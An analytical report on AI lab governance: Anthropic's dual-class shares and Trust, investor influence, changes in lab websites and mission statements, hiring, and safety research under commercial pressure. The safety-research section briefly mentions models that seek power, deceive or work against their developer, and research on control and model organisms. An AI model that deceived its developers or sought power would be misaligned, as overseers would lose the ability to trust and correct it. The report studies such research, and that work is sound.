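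Class F is a single share, so the founders keep their majority however much stock Anthropic issues. Each founder has about 240 million Class A shares, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. Anthropic has put 846.8 million shares, about 5% of the company, into a charitable fund, which implies that each founder owns roughly 1.4% and all seven together about 10%. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* gives an earlier figure of about 2% for Dario Amodei, one of the smallest stakes in decades for a founder taking a company public as chief executive. The stakes are small because the founders split their shares almost evenly and Anthropic then sold a great deal of stock to pay for compute, which would have ended their control without Class F.

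The founders vote the Class F share as a group. Any four of the seven can direct it, according to *Anthropic IPO Live* (Wise, 2026). If they can't reach a majority, as could happen if one founder left and the other six divided evenly, the share's votes follow the split among Class A holders. Class F disappears once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

This arrangement protects the founders from every outside shareholder, and it is common enough that cloud investors need not have been the reason for it. Of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025, 15 had more than one class of stock, according to figures Lichtenberg cites. The Class N terms affect Amazon and Google more directly. If their shares, 28% of the company, carried ordinary votes, they would have about 14% of the total vote while Class F exists, and the founders could always outvote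 them. After Class F disappeared, they would have about 28%, which could decide a close vote at a company with many small shareholders.

### Replacing the chief executive

Anthropic's board, like most companies' boards, hires and dismisses the chief executive. It has seven seats, and the Trust fills four of them, according to Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article. The founders normally decide who fills the other three through their 50.1%.

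The four directors chosen by the Trust could dismiss Amodei over the objections of the other three, but only if all four agreed. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that the trustees cannot dismiss him themselves, because the S-1 gives them no authority over day-to-day management. But they can replace any director they have appointed.

An empty board seat makes a dismissal harder. In early October 2026 only three of the board's six directors were the Trust's, so if those three had voted to dismiss Amodei and the other three had voted against, the vote would have tied and he would have stayed. The charter let him break ties on most questions, but not when he had a conflict of interest, as he surely would over his own job, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), which describes the charter shortly before the company's public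 offering.

The founders cannot use Class F to vote out the Trust's directors, but Mowshowitz reads the S-1 as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the Trust. A similar alliance of executives and staff returned Altman to OpenAI in 2023. OpenAI's employees had to threaten to resign, whereas Anthropic's employees have shares that carry votes in some such disputes. According to Rijo, employees who join a competitor lose those shares, so staff who left for Google could not keep voting.

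Amazon and Google have no vote at any point in this process. They could still tell directors which candidates they prefer, as Microsoft did with Altman, but Anthropic's board would be free to ignore them.

### Approving a sale

Under Delaware law, a company that wants to merge with another usually needs approval from its board and then from shareholders with a majority of the votes. At Anthropic, the four directors chosen by the Trust could block a sale when it came before the board. If the board approved the sale, four of the founders could still block it with their Class F shares alone.

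Anthropic warns public shareholders that they generally cannot affect the outcome of a shareholder vote "regardless of how they vote". If the founders deadlocked, however, Class A holders would in effect decide. Two charities have given Amodei permanent authority to vote their shares, according to Rijo. Those votes matter little as long as the founders agree, but they would help him in a deadlock.

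Even a hostile buyer that bought every Class A share would have 49.9% of the vote and no say over most of the board.

Amazon and Google cannot use their shares to force or block a sale of Anthropic. Google might well want to stop Amazon from buying the company, but it would have to persuade the founders, the Trust's directors or a competition authority. Microsoft had more power under its original contract with OpenAI, which required Microsoft's consent for any merger.

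A company can also give up something valuable without selling itself, for instance by handing over a copy of its best model. The charter that loops describes required Anthropic to warn the Trust before transferring a sufficiently capable model or before a majority of its shares changed hands. The warning gives the trustees time to act through the directors they have chosen, if those directors are in place, but it does not give them a veto.

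### Amazon's cap and the partners' other rights

One of the contracts published with the S-1 caps Amazon's stake at 12%, according to Rijo, yet Amazon held 14.6% of Anthropic on its first day of trading. This may be because the cap counts shares differently or applies only when Amazon converts its loans into stock, or because the two companies changed it before the offering.

The cap has kept Amazon's old loans from converting into shares, so Amazon is still a lender to Anthropic, and a company must normally repay its lenders before its shareholders get anything. The cap limits Amazon's control less than the lack of votes does, since a 20% stake in Class N would elect no more directors than a 12% stake.

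Delaware law requires companies to let the holders of a share class vote on any charter change that would harm that class's special rights, even if their shares normally have no vote. Amazon and Google probably own most of Class N, so together they could block a change that would harm Class N's rights. This power protects the value of their investment but gives them no say over what Anthropic builds.

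The published documents also include an investors' rights agreement and a stockholders' agreement. Investors often use contracts like these to get financial information or help selling their shares. Anthropic blacked out large parts of its commercial agreements, so outsiders cannot check every condition. But US rules let a company withhold only details that are not material to investors. A right to reject a new chief executive would surely be material, so the blacked-out parts are unlikely to give Amazon or Google one.

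Amazon and Google need formal information rights less than an ordinary investor does. They run much of Anthropic's compute and sell Claude through their own marketplaces, so they can see early if Anthropic is short of capacity or losing customers.

### How the Trust filled its seats

Anthropic announced its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023. The company was already a public benefit corporation, but that legal form does not make directors answer to the public. Anthropic wanted the Trust to give its directors the "requisite accountability and incentives" to balance profit against the public interest.

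*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Morley, Berger and Simmerman, 2023), written by the lawyers who designed the Trust, describes how it works. Five trustees serve one-year terms and choose their own successors after consulting Anthropic. They may ask the company for any information they reasonably need, though it can refuse in some cases, for example to protect customers' confidential data. The Trust could at first appoint one of Anthropic's five directors, then two and later three as time passed or the company raised more money.

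The trustees used this power slowly. They first appointed Jay Kreps, who ran the software company Confluent, in 2024. Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings followed in 2025. In April 2026 the Trust appointed Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Anthropic announced that directors appointed by the Trust now made up a majority of the board.

That majority lasted just over five weeks, until Kreps stepped down on 22 May, and it may not have been a majority of outsiders. Ewan Kingston, a business ethics professor who has traced the appointments, noticed that Anthropic never said who had appointed another director, Chris Liddell. He suspects that the company reached its majority by counting its own president, Daniela Amodei, as a Trust appointee. loops concludes instead, by a process of elimination, that the Trust appointed Liddell. It seems odd that readers had to guess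 which directors represented the Trust, since it is supposed to hold the company to its mission.

Kreps's seat was still empty more than four months later. Good directors for an AI lab are hard to find because many qualified people work for competitors or customers, and loops presumes that Kreps left over a conflict of interest. But while the seat was empty, Amodei could break most ties on the board. The trustees did not use their right to a board majority that summer, and investors did not have to intervene to prevent it.

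The Trust has also had trouble keeping members. By April 2024 it had lost Jason Matheny and Paul Christiano, the original trustees with the strongest background in AI safety. Zachary Robinson, who runs the Centre for Effective Altruism, left later. In a farewell statement published by Anthropic, he said he was impressed by how far the company's commitment to safety had endured as it grew. His praise is only weak evidence in the Trust's favour, because people rarely criticise a company in its own press release.

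Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court judge, left the Trust in August 2026 to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer, according to *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026). A trustee who hopes for a well-paid job at Anthropic has a reason to stay on good terms with its managers, which could weaken the trustee's independence, and the rule against financial interests does little about that. Cuéllar himself may have been an exacting trustee until he resigned.

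Four of the five seats were filled when Anthropic published its S-1:

- Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative.
- Richard Fontaine runs the Center for a New American Security, a think tank.
- Ben Bernanke is a former chair of the Federal Reserve and joined in the summer of 2026.
- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist, joined in October.

None of the trustees has spent a career on AI safety. Mowshowitz thinks the Trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than for AI safety. Kingston made a similar point before Stubbs joined, saying the trustees knew more about foreign policy and economic disruption than about the danger of humans losing control of AI, though he added that Bernanke had endorsed a book warning of that danger. Expertise matters because the trustees have to judge whether a director understands the risks of a new model,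 and they may have only a few weeks.

### Who can overrule the Trust

The longest-running criticism of the Trust is that a supermajority of stockholders could change its powers without the trustees' consent, under a clause the Trust's own lawyers disclosed. Critics feared that a few large investors could remove the Trust as soon as it cost them money. They couldn't tell how likely this was, because the lawyers didn't say how large the supermajority had to be or whether non-voting shares would count towards it.

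Morley and colleagues defended the clause as a "failsafe" that protects stockholders from the trustees' mistakes. They wrote that the Trust was new and untested, and that Anthropic saw it as a modest experiment. They also said that the required supermajority would grow over time, as the technology became more powerful. Their defense is a reasonable answer to the worry that five unelected people might ruin a company, but a poor one to the critics' main worry, because investors would want to use the clause precisely when profit and safety conflict.

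Some critics also objected that stockholders could sue to enforce the trust agreement. This seems less serious, because someone has to be able to sue if the trustees neglect their duty. The Trust serves a purpose and has no named beneficiaries, and the public it is ultimately meant to help has no right to sue.

The clause still drew criticism in June 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that month on a law paper that judged Anthropic's structure better than OpenAI's but noted that a supermajority of investors could end the Trust. Bilanz still called the Trust opaque four days before the S-1 appeared.

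In 2026 Anthropic published the trust agreement with its S-1. For the previous three years, outsiders had to rely on summaries. If Mowshowitz is right, the founders and employees now seem best placed to overrule the Trust under the 2026 documents, instead of the investors. The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported in September that Anthropic was asking its shareholders to approve the founders' new powers. Those shareholders were agreeing to give up influence just before an offering that would make many of them rich.

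The change makes the Trust safer from Amazon and Google, which have no Class F or Class E shares. It is less clear that the change helps the Trust restrain Anthropic's management, because the founders run the company. They cannot overrule the Trust without the employees, many of whom joined Anthropic because of its mission. But employees are also paid partly in stock, and a pending share sale was at risk when OpenAI's staff demanded Altman's return. The founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which reduces but doesn't remove their interest in the share price.

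The balance of votes will shift again when the founders leave. The Trust would still choose a majority of the board, but without Class F, public shareholders would elect the other three directors and vote on any sale. Mowshowitz expects the Trust to run Anthropic from then on.

### What Amazon and Google can still influence

The share classes would stop Amazon and Google from voting out a board they disliked. If the directors chosen by the Trust wanted to hold back a profitable model for six months, neither company could outvote them, even by buying more Class N shares.

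The directors would still have to consider the consequences of the delay. Anthropic owes Amazon and Google at least $231 billion for compute over the next decade, regardless of who sits on its board, and Google can defer some of its funding if revenue falls short. Both companies could also hire unhappy researchers, as Microsoft offered to do in 2023, when OpenAI's directors had enough votes to fire Sam Altman but ended up reinstating him. Public shareholders cannot vote the directors out either, but they can sell their shares. The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) predicts that the company will spend its first years on the market asking shareholders to be patient while it burns through billions of dollars.

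Anthropic's cash gives its directors more freedom than OpenAI's directors had, and the company could probably afford to delay one model without asking Amazon or Google for help. But a pause of several years would eventually force Anthropic to renegotiate with the companies it owes.

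## Websites, mission statements and job advertisements since 2022

Before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind described themselves mainly as research organisations. By 2026 all three promoted models and apps on their websites. Nobody seems to have compared the three sites systematically, so the evidence comes from archived copies of individual pages. OpenAI's tax returns, a study of its articles and a count of job advertisements provide some firmer evidence.

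A new home page is reasonable evidence that a lab's priorities changed, but poor evidence of who changed them. Marketing shows only what a lab wants outsiders to notice, and any company with a popular new product will advertise it, whoever its investors are. Votes and contracts are better evidence of what an investor can do to a lab.

### What visitors to the three websites saw

| | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT | 2026 |
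|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | November 2022: menu of API, Research, Blog and About | January 2023: same menu, with a banner for ChatGPT | April: home page promotes ChatGPT; menu of Research, Products, Business, Developers, Company and Foundation |
| Anthropic | 2022: describes itself as a safety and research company | Spring 2024: Claude and the API come before Research in the menu | June: newest model first, then other recent announcements |
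| DeepMind | September 2022: mission to "solve intelligence" | May 2024: Gemini and other new models come before AlphaFold | May: menu of Models, Research, Science and About, with buttons for Gemini |

OpenAI's site was the most commercial of the three before ChatGPT. In OpenAI's nonprofit years, the site's menu listed Research, Systems, About and Blog. OpenAI wrote that its 60 researchers and engineers would pursue its mission "regardless of the opportunities for selfish gain", and promised not to keep information private for private benefit. By 25 November 2022, five days before ChatGPT came out, OpenAI had put its API first in the menu, ahead of research. Seven weeks later, it had kept the same menu and added an invitation to try ChatGPT.

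The 2026 home page is aimed at a much wider public. According to kiroku.today's *openai.com archives*, a web archive's description of the page in April, it promotes ChatGPT for recipes, travel plans, household budgets and vocabulary quizzes, as well as code. Business customers and developers have their own menu entries. Research is now the first item in the menu, whereas in 2022 it came after the API. Few people would conclude that OpenAI had become less commercial, so menu order is weak evidence of a company's priorities.

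Anthropic changed more, because it had no products to sell at first. In 2022 it announced that it had raised $580 million and said the money would pay for "large-scale experimental infrastructure" to study and improve the safety of AI models. By spring 2024 the headline on its website was "AI research and products that put safety at the frontier". Anthropic presented Claude to the public as "your friendly assistant" and told companies that they could "unlock business value with AI", with its work on safety further down the page. The headline was the same in June 2026, above an announcement of Anthropic's Fable 5 model.

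DeepMind rewrote both its mission and its home page. In September 2022 DeepMind (2022) gave its mission as "to solve intelligence, to advance science and benefit humanity", and in November 2025 Google DeepMind gave it as building AI responsibly to benefit humanity. The later version doesn't mention science, although science still had its own place in the menu. Google DeepMind's *Latest news*, the text of its home page in May 2024, opens with a faster version of Gemini and new tools for making video and images. AlphaFold comes last in the list of the lab's main technologies.

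DeepMind's site still covers science. Of the seven latest news items on the November 2025 home page, three were about models, and the others covered research, science and safety. But even the science pages now promote products. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), a blog post about its system for discovering algorithms, has buttons for trying Gemini or building with it. In July 2026, Google DeepMind published an outline of its site that has a separate heading for apps and developer platforms.

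The labs' descriptions of themselves have changed less than their home pages. The company page *Making AI systems you can rely on* still described Anthropic in June 2026 as "an AI safety and research company", and mentioned products only as one way it puts its systems to use. OpenAI's *About* calls it a "research and deployment company". DeepMind's equivalent page is mostly a history of research, from Atari games to protein structures, and ends with a promise of "research breakthroughs and transformative products".

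The companies may sincerely mean what these pages say, but the pages may also be out of date. Google DeepMind's page still calls Google's chatbot Bard, a name Google dropped in early 2024. Companies rewrite their home pages whenever they have something to launch, but they can leave an "about" page unchanged for years because nobody has a reason to edit it.

### OpenAI's mission on its tax returns

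American nonprofits must describe their mission on their annual tax return. The US tax authority can use the answer to judge whether an organisation still deserves its tax exemption, so the wording has legal weight. In *The evolution of OpenAI’s mission statement*, Willison (2026) compared OpenAI's answers for 2016 to 2024.

In the 2016 version, OpenAI's goal was to develop digital intelligence for the good of humanity as a whole, and it described itself as "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". It wanted to help the world build safe AI and to share its plans and capabilities openly. OpenAI then changed the text in five of the next eight returns:

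- **2018:** It dropped the promise to share its plans and to work as part of a larger community.
- **2020:** "Humanity as a whole" became "humanity".
- **2021:** OpenAI would build general-purpose AI itself and "responsibly deploy" it, instead of helping the world to build it.
- **2022:** It added that this AI should benefit humanity "safely".
- **2024:** It replaced the whole text with one sentence, which gives its mission as ensuring that AGI "benefits all of humanity".

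The 2024 change removed both safety and the phrase about financial return from the mission on OpenAI's tax return. The new sentence comes from the OpenAI Charter of April 2018, which also promises to try to build "safe and beneficial AGI". OpenAI had therefore been using the shorter mission elsewhere for six years, so the removal of the word "safety" from the tax return does not show that OpenAI had just stopped caring about it. The change still matters legally, because an authority could have questioned whether a company with OpenAI's financial obligations to its investors was really "unconstrained", whereas it would be hard to prove that OpenAI had violated the new sentence.

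Surprisingly, OpenAI also still used the phrase about financial return in its tax return for 2023, a year when it sold ChatGPT subscriptions and promised Microsoft a large part of its future profits. The tax return covers only the nonprofit, which could perhaps still call itself unconstrained while the company it controlled raised billions. Either way, the wording is a poor indicator of when OpenAI's business changed.

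The edits are also hard to date precisely, because a nonprofit files its return after the year has ended. OpenAI therefore submitted the 2018 text no earlier than 2019, the year Microsoft first invested. This timing is weak evidence that Microsoft had something to do with the lost promise of openness, because OpenAI's early "about" page had already said that it expected to keep some technology private in the long run, for safety reasons. OpenAI would have prepared the 2024 return in 2025, while it was negotiating its new structure with two attorneys general. Its lawyers probably preferred a mission that would fit any structure those talks produced.

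There is no good comparison with the other labs. Willison points out that Anthropic does not have to file such returns because it is a public benefit corporation rather than a nonprofit. He found roughly equivalent documents from Anthropic but thought them much less interesting.

### "Safety", "ethics" and "policy" in OpenAI's articles

The most systematic study of how a lab describes its work, *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo, 2026), covers only OpenAI. It draws on 424 articles from the news and research sections of OpenAI's website, published between December 2015 and July 2025, and on 180 research publications that OpenAI wrote or co-wrote. The researchers sorted words into 75 concepts, counted each concept by year, used software to group related phrases, and then read the texts that mentioned ethics or carried a safety label.

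References to safety in the web articles rose from 64 in 2022 to 384 in 2023 and 687 in 2024. References to risk rose from 45 in 2022 to 386 in 2024. "Ethics" never appeared more than seven times in a year, and only 16 of the 424 articles (3.8%) used any form of the word. The article that used it most announced a new compliance chief whose previous job title at Uber included "ethics". A larger share of research publications, about 17%, mentioned ethics, and two of the three that mentioned it most had outside co-authors.

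Such counts can mislead when a word's main meaning changes, as it did with "policy" in OpenAI's articles. The word appeared 143 times in 2017, ten times in 2020 and 122 times in 2024. In 2017 it was mostly a technical term from reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), where a policy is the rule a system follows to choose its next action. By 2024 it mostly referred to governance and to rules for using OpenAI's products. OpenAI had barely written about regulation in 2017, so the totals alone could wrongly suggest that it lost interest in the subject and then regained it.

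Wilfley and colleagues conclude that OpenAI has absorbed ethics into a narrower idea of safety, which favours technical experts over the communities that AI affects. They also write that the company "increasingly omits" the vocabulary of ethics, but their own figures do not support this. OpenAI had almost never used the word "ethics" to begin with. It does not appear in the annual counts from 2015 to 2018, when OpenAI was purely a nonprofit, and its count was highest in 2024.

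The growth in the use of "safety" is real, but its size is uncertain because the published annual figures are totals, not rates. If OpenAI published more or longer articles in 2023 and 2024, the counts for most common words would have risen. The counts for "responsible", "trustworthy" and "governance" also rose. An earlier jump in references to safety, from 30 in 2018 to 121 in 2019, partly reflects the release of Safety Gym, a set of software environments for testing AI agents.

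The study also did not single out words such as "customer" or "price", so it measures the turn to products only indirectly. A company with hundreds of millions of users has to tell them, and governments, why its products are safe, and that alone could explain much of the increase. A lab that mentions safety more often also may not do more safety research. Wilfley and colleagues call for similar studies of other companies, which would show whether the change in vocabulary was limited to OpenAI.

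### Whom the labs want to hire

Job advertisements are harder to dismiss as marketing, because a company that advertises a post usually intends to fill it. In *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, Denain and Hutcheson (2026) counted the labs' open positions in early March 2026 for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. In the table, "sales and related work" includes technical staff who help customers use AI, and the "adoption" row counts only those staff.

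| Share of open positions | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Sales and related work, a year earlier | 18% | 17% |
| Sales and related work, March 2026 | 28% | 31% |
| Adoption, a year earlier | 11% | 5% |
| Adoption, March 2026 | 17% | 11% |
| Research, March 2026 | 7% | 12% |

Sales had become the largest category at both companies. In October 2022 OpenAI had invited applications in research, engineering, operations, people, finance and policy, without mentioning sales. That list was probably incomplete, because OpenAI was already recruiting people to sell its models that year, but a similar list today would include sales.

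Denain and Hutcheson warn that advertisements describe vacancies rather than existing staff, and that one advertisement may lead to ten hires or to none. They also give no earlier figure for research, so research's share of openings may have been low for years. A small share can still mean many jobs. OpenAI's 21 advertised jobs in chip development made up 3% of its openings, which implies about 700 openings in all and roughly 50 in research, nearly as many as all the researchers and engineers it once said it had as a nonprofit.

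Research and development accounted for most of Anthropic's compute in the first half of 2026, but only 12% of its advertised jobs in March. Selling software to large companies takes far more people than training a model, which mostly requires chips. Job advertisements alone therefore understate how much of Anthropic's effort goes into building models.

DeepMind's job advertisements are misleading because they make it look more like a pure research lab than OpenAI or Anthropic. Denain and Hutcheson found almost nothing in them about sales. DeepMind has little need to hire salespeople because Google's existing sales force already sells Gemini. It was hiring for other products, with nine openings in robotics and two for augmented-reality glasses. OpenAI had 15 openings for a portable consumer device.

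### Whether to call them labs

In 2024 some people in the AI safety community began to argue that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind should no longer be called "labs", mainly because the word makes them sound like harmless groups of scientists. Laboratories do not normally run software with hundreds of millions of users, employ large numbers of lobbyists or compete for tens of billions of dollars in investment. Facebook and Amazon also employ many researchers, the critics argued, but nobody calls either company a lab. They accepted that there are labs inside OpenAI and its competitors, but thought the word should be reserved for universities and small research organisations that test AI systems or study their safety.

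The word "lab" makes AI developers seem more trustworthy, because people tend to trust scientists more than companies with something to sell. The labs' "about" pages take advantage of this by emphasizing research. "Company" is accurate for OpenAI and Anthropic but fits DeepMind less well, since DeepMind is a division of Google. That may be one reason people keep using "lab", which covers all three.

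But "lab" has never meant an organisation free of commercial interests. Bell Labs, whose scientists invented the transistor, belonged to the telephone company AT&T. The more important difference is that Bell Labs left selling to the rest of AT&T, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic sell their own products. DeepMind was much closer to the Bell Labs model until Google gave it responsibility for the Gemini app.

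### Comparing the dates of the investments and the changes

The archived index of OpenAI's blog allows a rough test of whether Microsoft or ChatGPT turned OpenAI into a product company, because it lists the company's posts since 2015 with their dates and labels. A change caused by Microsoft should appear some time after its first investment in July 2019, while one caused by ChatGPT should appear after its release in November 2022. A post can have more than one label.

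| Year | Posts | Labelled "Research" | Labelled "API" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 28 | 26 | 0 |
| 2018 | 38 | 26 | 0 |
| 2019 | 28 | 19 | 0 |
| 2020 | 13 | 7 | 1 |
| 2021 | 18 | 9 | 4 |
| 2022, to 25 November | 24 | 12 | 4 |

OpenAI was already promoting products before ChatGPT made them famous and much more profitable to advertise. It launched its API in June 2020. In 2022, seven of the 12 posts without a research label were about DALL·E, its image generator, which it opened to everyone that September.

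The share of research posts fell most sharply between 2017 and 2018, before Microsoft had invested anything, so that fall is not evidence of the investment's effect. It resulted mostly from posts about fellowships, contests and hackathons. Posts about the API are a better measure of commercial work, and they began 11 months after Microsoft's investment.

That interval is consistent with pressure from Microsoft, but it would have been odd for Microsoft to demand the API, because it put OpenAI in a business that OpenAI had meant to leave to Microsoft. Microsoft did gain from the sales, so it had no strong reason to object. GPT-3, the model behind the API, was also the first that OpenAI could easily have sold to other companies, and it had been expensive to train. OpenAI would therefore have had a motive to sell access regardless of who had paid for the computer.

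The events of early 2023 happened too close together to separate their effects. In mid-January, OpenAI's web page for its image generator, *DALL·E 2*, had an ordinary address. By 7 March, OpenAI had moved it to a part of the site with "product" in its address. Between those dates, Microsoft committed up to $10 billion to OpenAI, and OpenAI introduced its ChatGPT subscription. OpenAI was still hardly a polished consumer business, since it took six months after ChatGPT's release to produce an iPhone app and eight to produce an Android app.

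DeepMind allows a much cleaner comparison, because Google bought it years before ChatGPT's release. *Who We Are*, DeepMind's home page in October 2014, says that the company is "pleased to be part of Google", gives its mission as "Solve Intelligence" and invites researchers to apply for jobs, but offers nothing to buy. The mission was still much the same in September 2022, so ownership by Google was not enough to change how DeepMind presented itself. That presentation changed in the next 20 months, after OpenAI had released ChatGPT.

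Amazon's money cannot have been the reason Anthropic released Claude in March 2023, because Amazon announced its first investment about six months later. Google had already invested, so its money could have been a reason. But Anthropic also had to compete with ChatGPT, and it would have needed revenue to train larger models whichever company had backed it.

The best comparison would be a lab with no cloud company behind it, and the nearest example is Elon Musk's xAI. Denain and Hutcheson found that it was advertising for people to sell to governments in the United States, London and Dubai. It had only three such openings, against ten each at OpenAI and Anthropic, and they do not report what share of its vacancies were in sales. Still, xAI was trying to sell to some of the same customers without having to please Microsoft, Amazon or Google. Competition for those customers explains the similar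 hiring at OpenAI and Anthropic better than any one investor's preferences do.

Ownership is easier to see in a home page's links than in its slogans. In November 2025, the links for trying DeepMind's models led to Google services, including the Gemini app and a tool on Google's cloud. An independent DeepMind might have promoted its models just as hard, but it would have had less reason to send every visitor to Google. In spring 2024, Anthropic's home page linked to Claude and Anthropic's own API and did not mention Amazon or Google, although both were already investors. Two years later, nearly half of Anthropic's revenue came through cloud marketplaces, so a partner can be essential to a lab's business without appearing on its home page.

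## Safety research and safety promises under commercial pressure

Safety research takes up staff and chips that could go into products, and a lab that promises to hold back a dangerous model could lose its lead. Both are therefore better tests of what a lab will give up for safety than the word "safety" on its website, which requires no sacrifice.

### What the labs publish about safety

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) counts the papers on preventing large-scale accidents or misuse that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. It finds 80, drawn from the companies' websites and an online archive of research papers, and puts each in the category that fits it best. It also considers whether each kind of research would improve a company's reputation, prepare it for regulation or make its products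 more useful. The last column of the table condenses these comments.

| Topic | Papers | Commercial value to a lab |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback: training models on people's judgements of their answers | 31 | High: makes chatbots more helpful and less offensive |
| Interpretability: working out how a model reasons from its internal numbers | 19 | Indirect: helps with hiring and may lead to better designs |
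| Robustness: keeping models reliable in unusual situations or under attack | 10 | High: customers can use them for riskier work |
| Evaluations: testing for dangerous abilities or behaviour | 9 | Moderate: helps to satisfy regulators |
| Power-seeking: measuring and reducing a model's tendency to gain power | 3 | Low: could make AI agents less useful |
| Honesty: getting models to report what they have learned accurately | 3 | High: fewer false answers |
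| Safety by design: alternatives to today's training methods | 2 | Low: unlikely to improve current products |
| Unlearning: removing dangerous knowledge from a model | 2 | Limited: helps with privacy law |
| Model organisms: building misbehaving models in order to study them | 1 | Low: could bring bad publicity and lawsuits |
| Multi-agent safety: preventing harm when AI systems interact | 0 | Mixed: useful for agents, but blame is hard to assign |
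| Control: limiting the harm a model can do even if it works against its developer | 0 | Low: mainly allows wider use of risky models |

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the topic with the most papers, is also one of the most profitable. People rate a model's answers, and the lab trains the model to give more of the kind they prefer. Researchers first developed this as a safety technique, but it also made chatbots much more useful. Building deceptive models to study them is among the topics with the fewest papers. A company that does this may alarm the public and encourage regulation. It also creates a record that it knew about the danger, which could count against it in court.

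Commercial value does not explain every row of the table. Honest models would be worth a lot to the labs, yet the labs published only three papers on honesty, perhaps because they prefer to keep such work from competitors. Interpretability is slow to bring commercial benefits but ranks second, largely because Anthropic published so much of it. Delaney and colleagues suggest that this may reflect Anthropic's own values and history. Anthropic's researchers also pioneered model organisms, against the company's apparent interest. The table does not show the influence of any particular investor either, because every company that sells AI models would profit from much the same topics.

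Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, studied a much larger set of papers and were more interested in what happens after a model's release. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, written at five companies (the three labs, Meta and Microsoft) and six American universities. With a language model's help, they picked out 1,178 papers on safety and reliability and sorted them into eight categories:

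- testing and evaluation
- alignment, or getting models to behave as people intend
- risks after release
- ethics and bias
- the safety of AI agents
- interpretability
- policy and governance
- privacy and security

The companies concentrated on testing and alignment, which mostly take place before release.

A separate keyword search found that only 4% of the companies' papers on generative AI covered risky uses or effects of AI, including in medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. None dealt with people becoming addicted to chatbots or forming relationships with them, although families had already sued the chatbot company Character.ai over harm to teenagers.

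Strauss and colleagues blame this gap partly on commercial incentives, since a company has little reason to publish evidence that its product hurts people. Universities don't have that incentive because they don't sell chatbots, yet their share was only 6%. Academics lack data, because the companies hold the records of how people use their products.

The figures for individual topics support the commercial explanation better. Relative to their total output, the companies published about twice as many papers as the universities on accuracy, which includes false statements and coding errors, but only about a third as many on misinformation. Customers complain about inaccurate answers, whereas misinformation mostly harms other people. The numbers are small, with 24 company papers on accuracy and eight on misinformation. The search was also narrow. Its listed terms for medicine were hospitals,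 clinicians and health insurance, so it could have missed a paper about patients or diagnosis.

Strauss and colleagues also blame the labs' interest in existential risk, which they say shifts attention from present harm to speculative dangers from future models. Delaney and colleagues have nearly the opposite worry, that companies will neglect speculative research because it takes too long to pay off. Labs that publish mainly on how to improve and test their next model could be neglecting both present harm and speculative research.

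Neither study could count research that a lab kept to itself. Delaney and colleagues think this matters most for robustness, because a paper on stopping attacks can also help attackers. Strauss and colleagues left out system cards, the reports that labs issue with new models and that describe many of their safety tests. They also found that Google DeepMind published far fewer papers on generative AI in 2024 than in 2023. DeepMind's stricter publication rules may be one reason, but Microsoft and three of the universities published less too. A lab with fewer safety papers may therefore be doing less safety research or only publishing less of it.

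### OpenAI's promise to help a competitor

OpenAI's 2018 Charter promised that if another careful project came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping. Amodei, who still worked at OpenAI, wanted Microsoft's 2019 investment to leave this promise intact. This was first on his list of safety demands, and Altman agreed to it.

As the deal was closing, Amodei found a new term that let Microsoft block any merger, according to a New Yorker investigation that Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI #16*. Altman denied that the term existed, so Amodei read it aloud to him. Altman says he does not remember this. The story comes mainly from Amodei, who now runs a competitor, but OpenAI's internal memo from that June also lists mergers among decisions that needed investors' approval.

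Amodei said that "eighty per cent of the charter was just betrayed". That seems too strong, because OpenAI could still have helped a competitor without merging with it, and large investors commonly ask for a say over mergers. But OpenAI had made the promise to the public, and in this case pressure from its investor had plainly made part of it depend on Microsoft's consent.

### The promise of 20% of OpenAI's compute

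On 5 July 2023 OpenAI announced a team to work out, within four years, how to control AI systems much smarter than people, a problem it called superalignment. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date" over those four years. Sutskever and Jan Leike, OpenAI's head of alignment, would lead the team.

The promise was potentially worth more than $1 billion, according to the New Yorker investigation. It also helped OpenAI keep safety researchers who might otherwise have left; Leike told the magazine it was "a pretty effective retention tool".

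The wording gave OpenAI a lot of discretion. The 20% applied to the compute it had secured by July 2023, so the promised amount would shrink as a share of its total compute as OpenAI bought more. OpenAI also did not say how it would divide the amount across the four years. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cites a person familiar with the team's work who said the researchers never learned how to count the 20%. It could have meant 20% every year, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year for the first three years and most of the rest in the fourth.

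Six people familiar with the superalignment team's work told Kahn that the team never received close to 20%. OpenAI set its compute budget every quarter, and teams could ask for extra chips in between. Managers routinely refused the superalignment team's requests, even though its total use was far below the promised level. Bob McGrew, OpenAI's vice president of research, told the team about the refusals, and Murati was among those who made the decisions.

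Four people who worked on or closely with the team told The New Yorker that it received between 1% and 2% of the company's compute. One researcher said most of that compute was on the oldest machines, with the worst chips. When Leike complained, Murati reportedly told him to stop pressing the point, saying the commitment had never been realistic.

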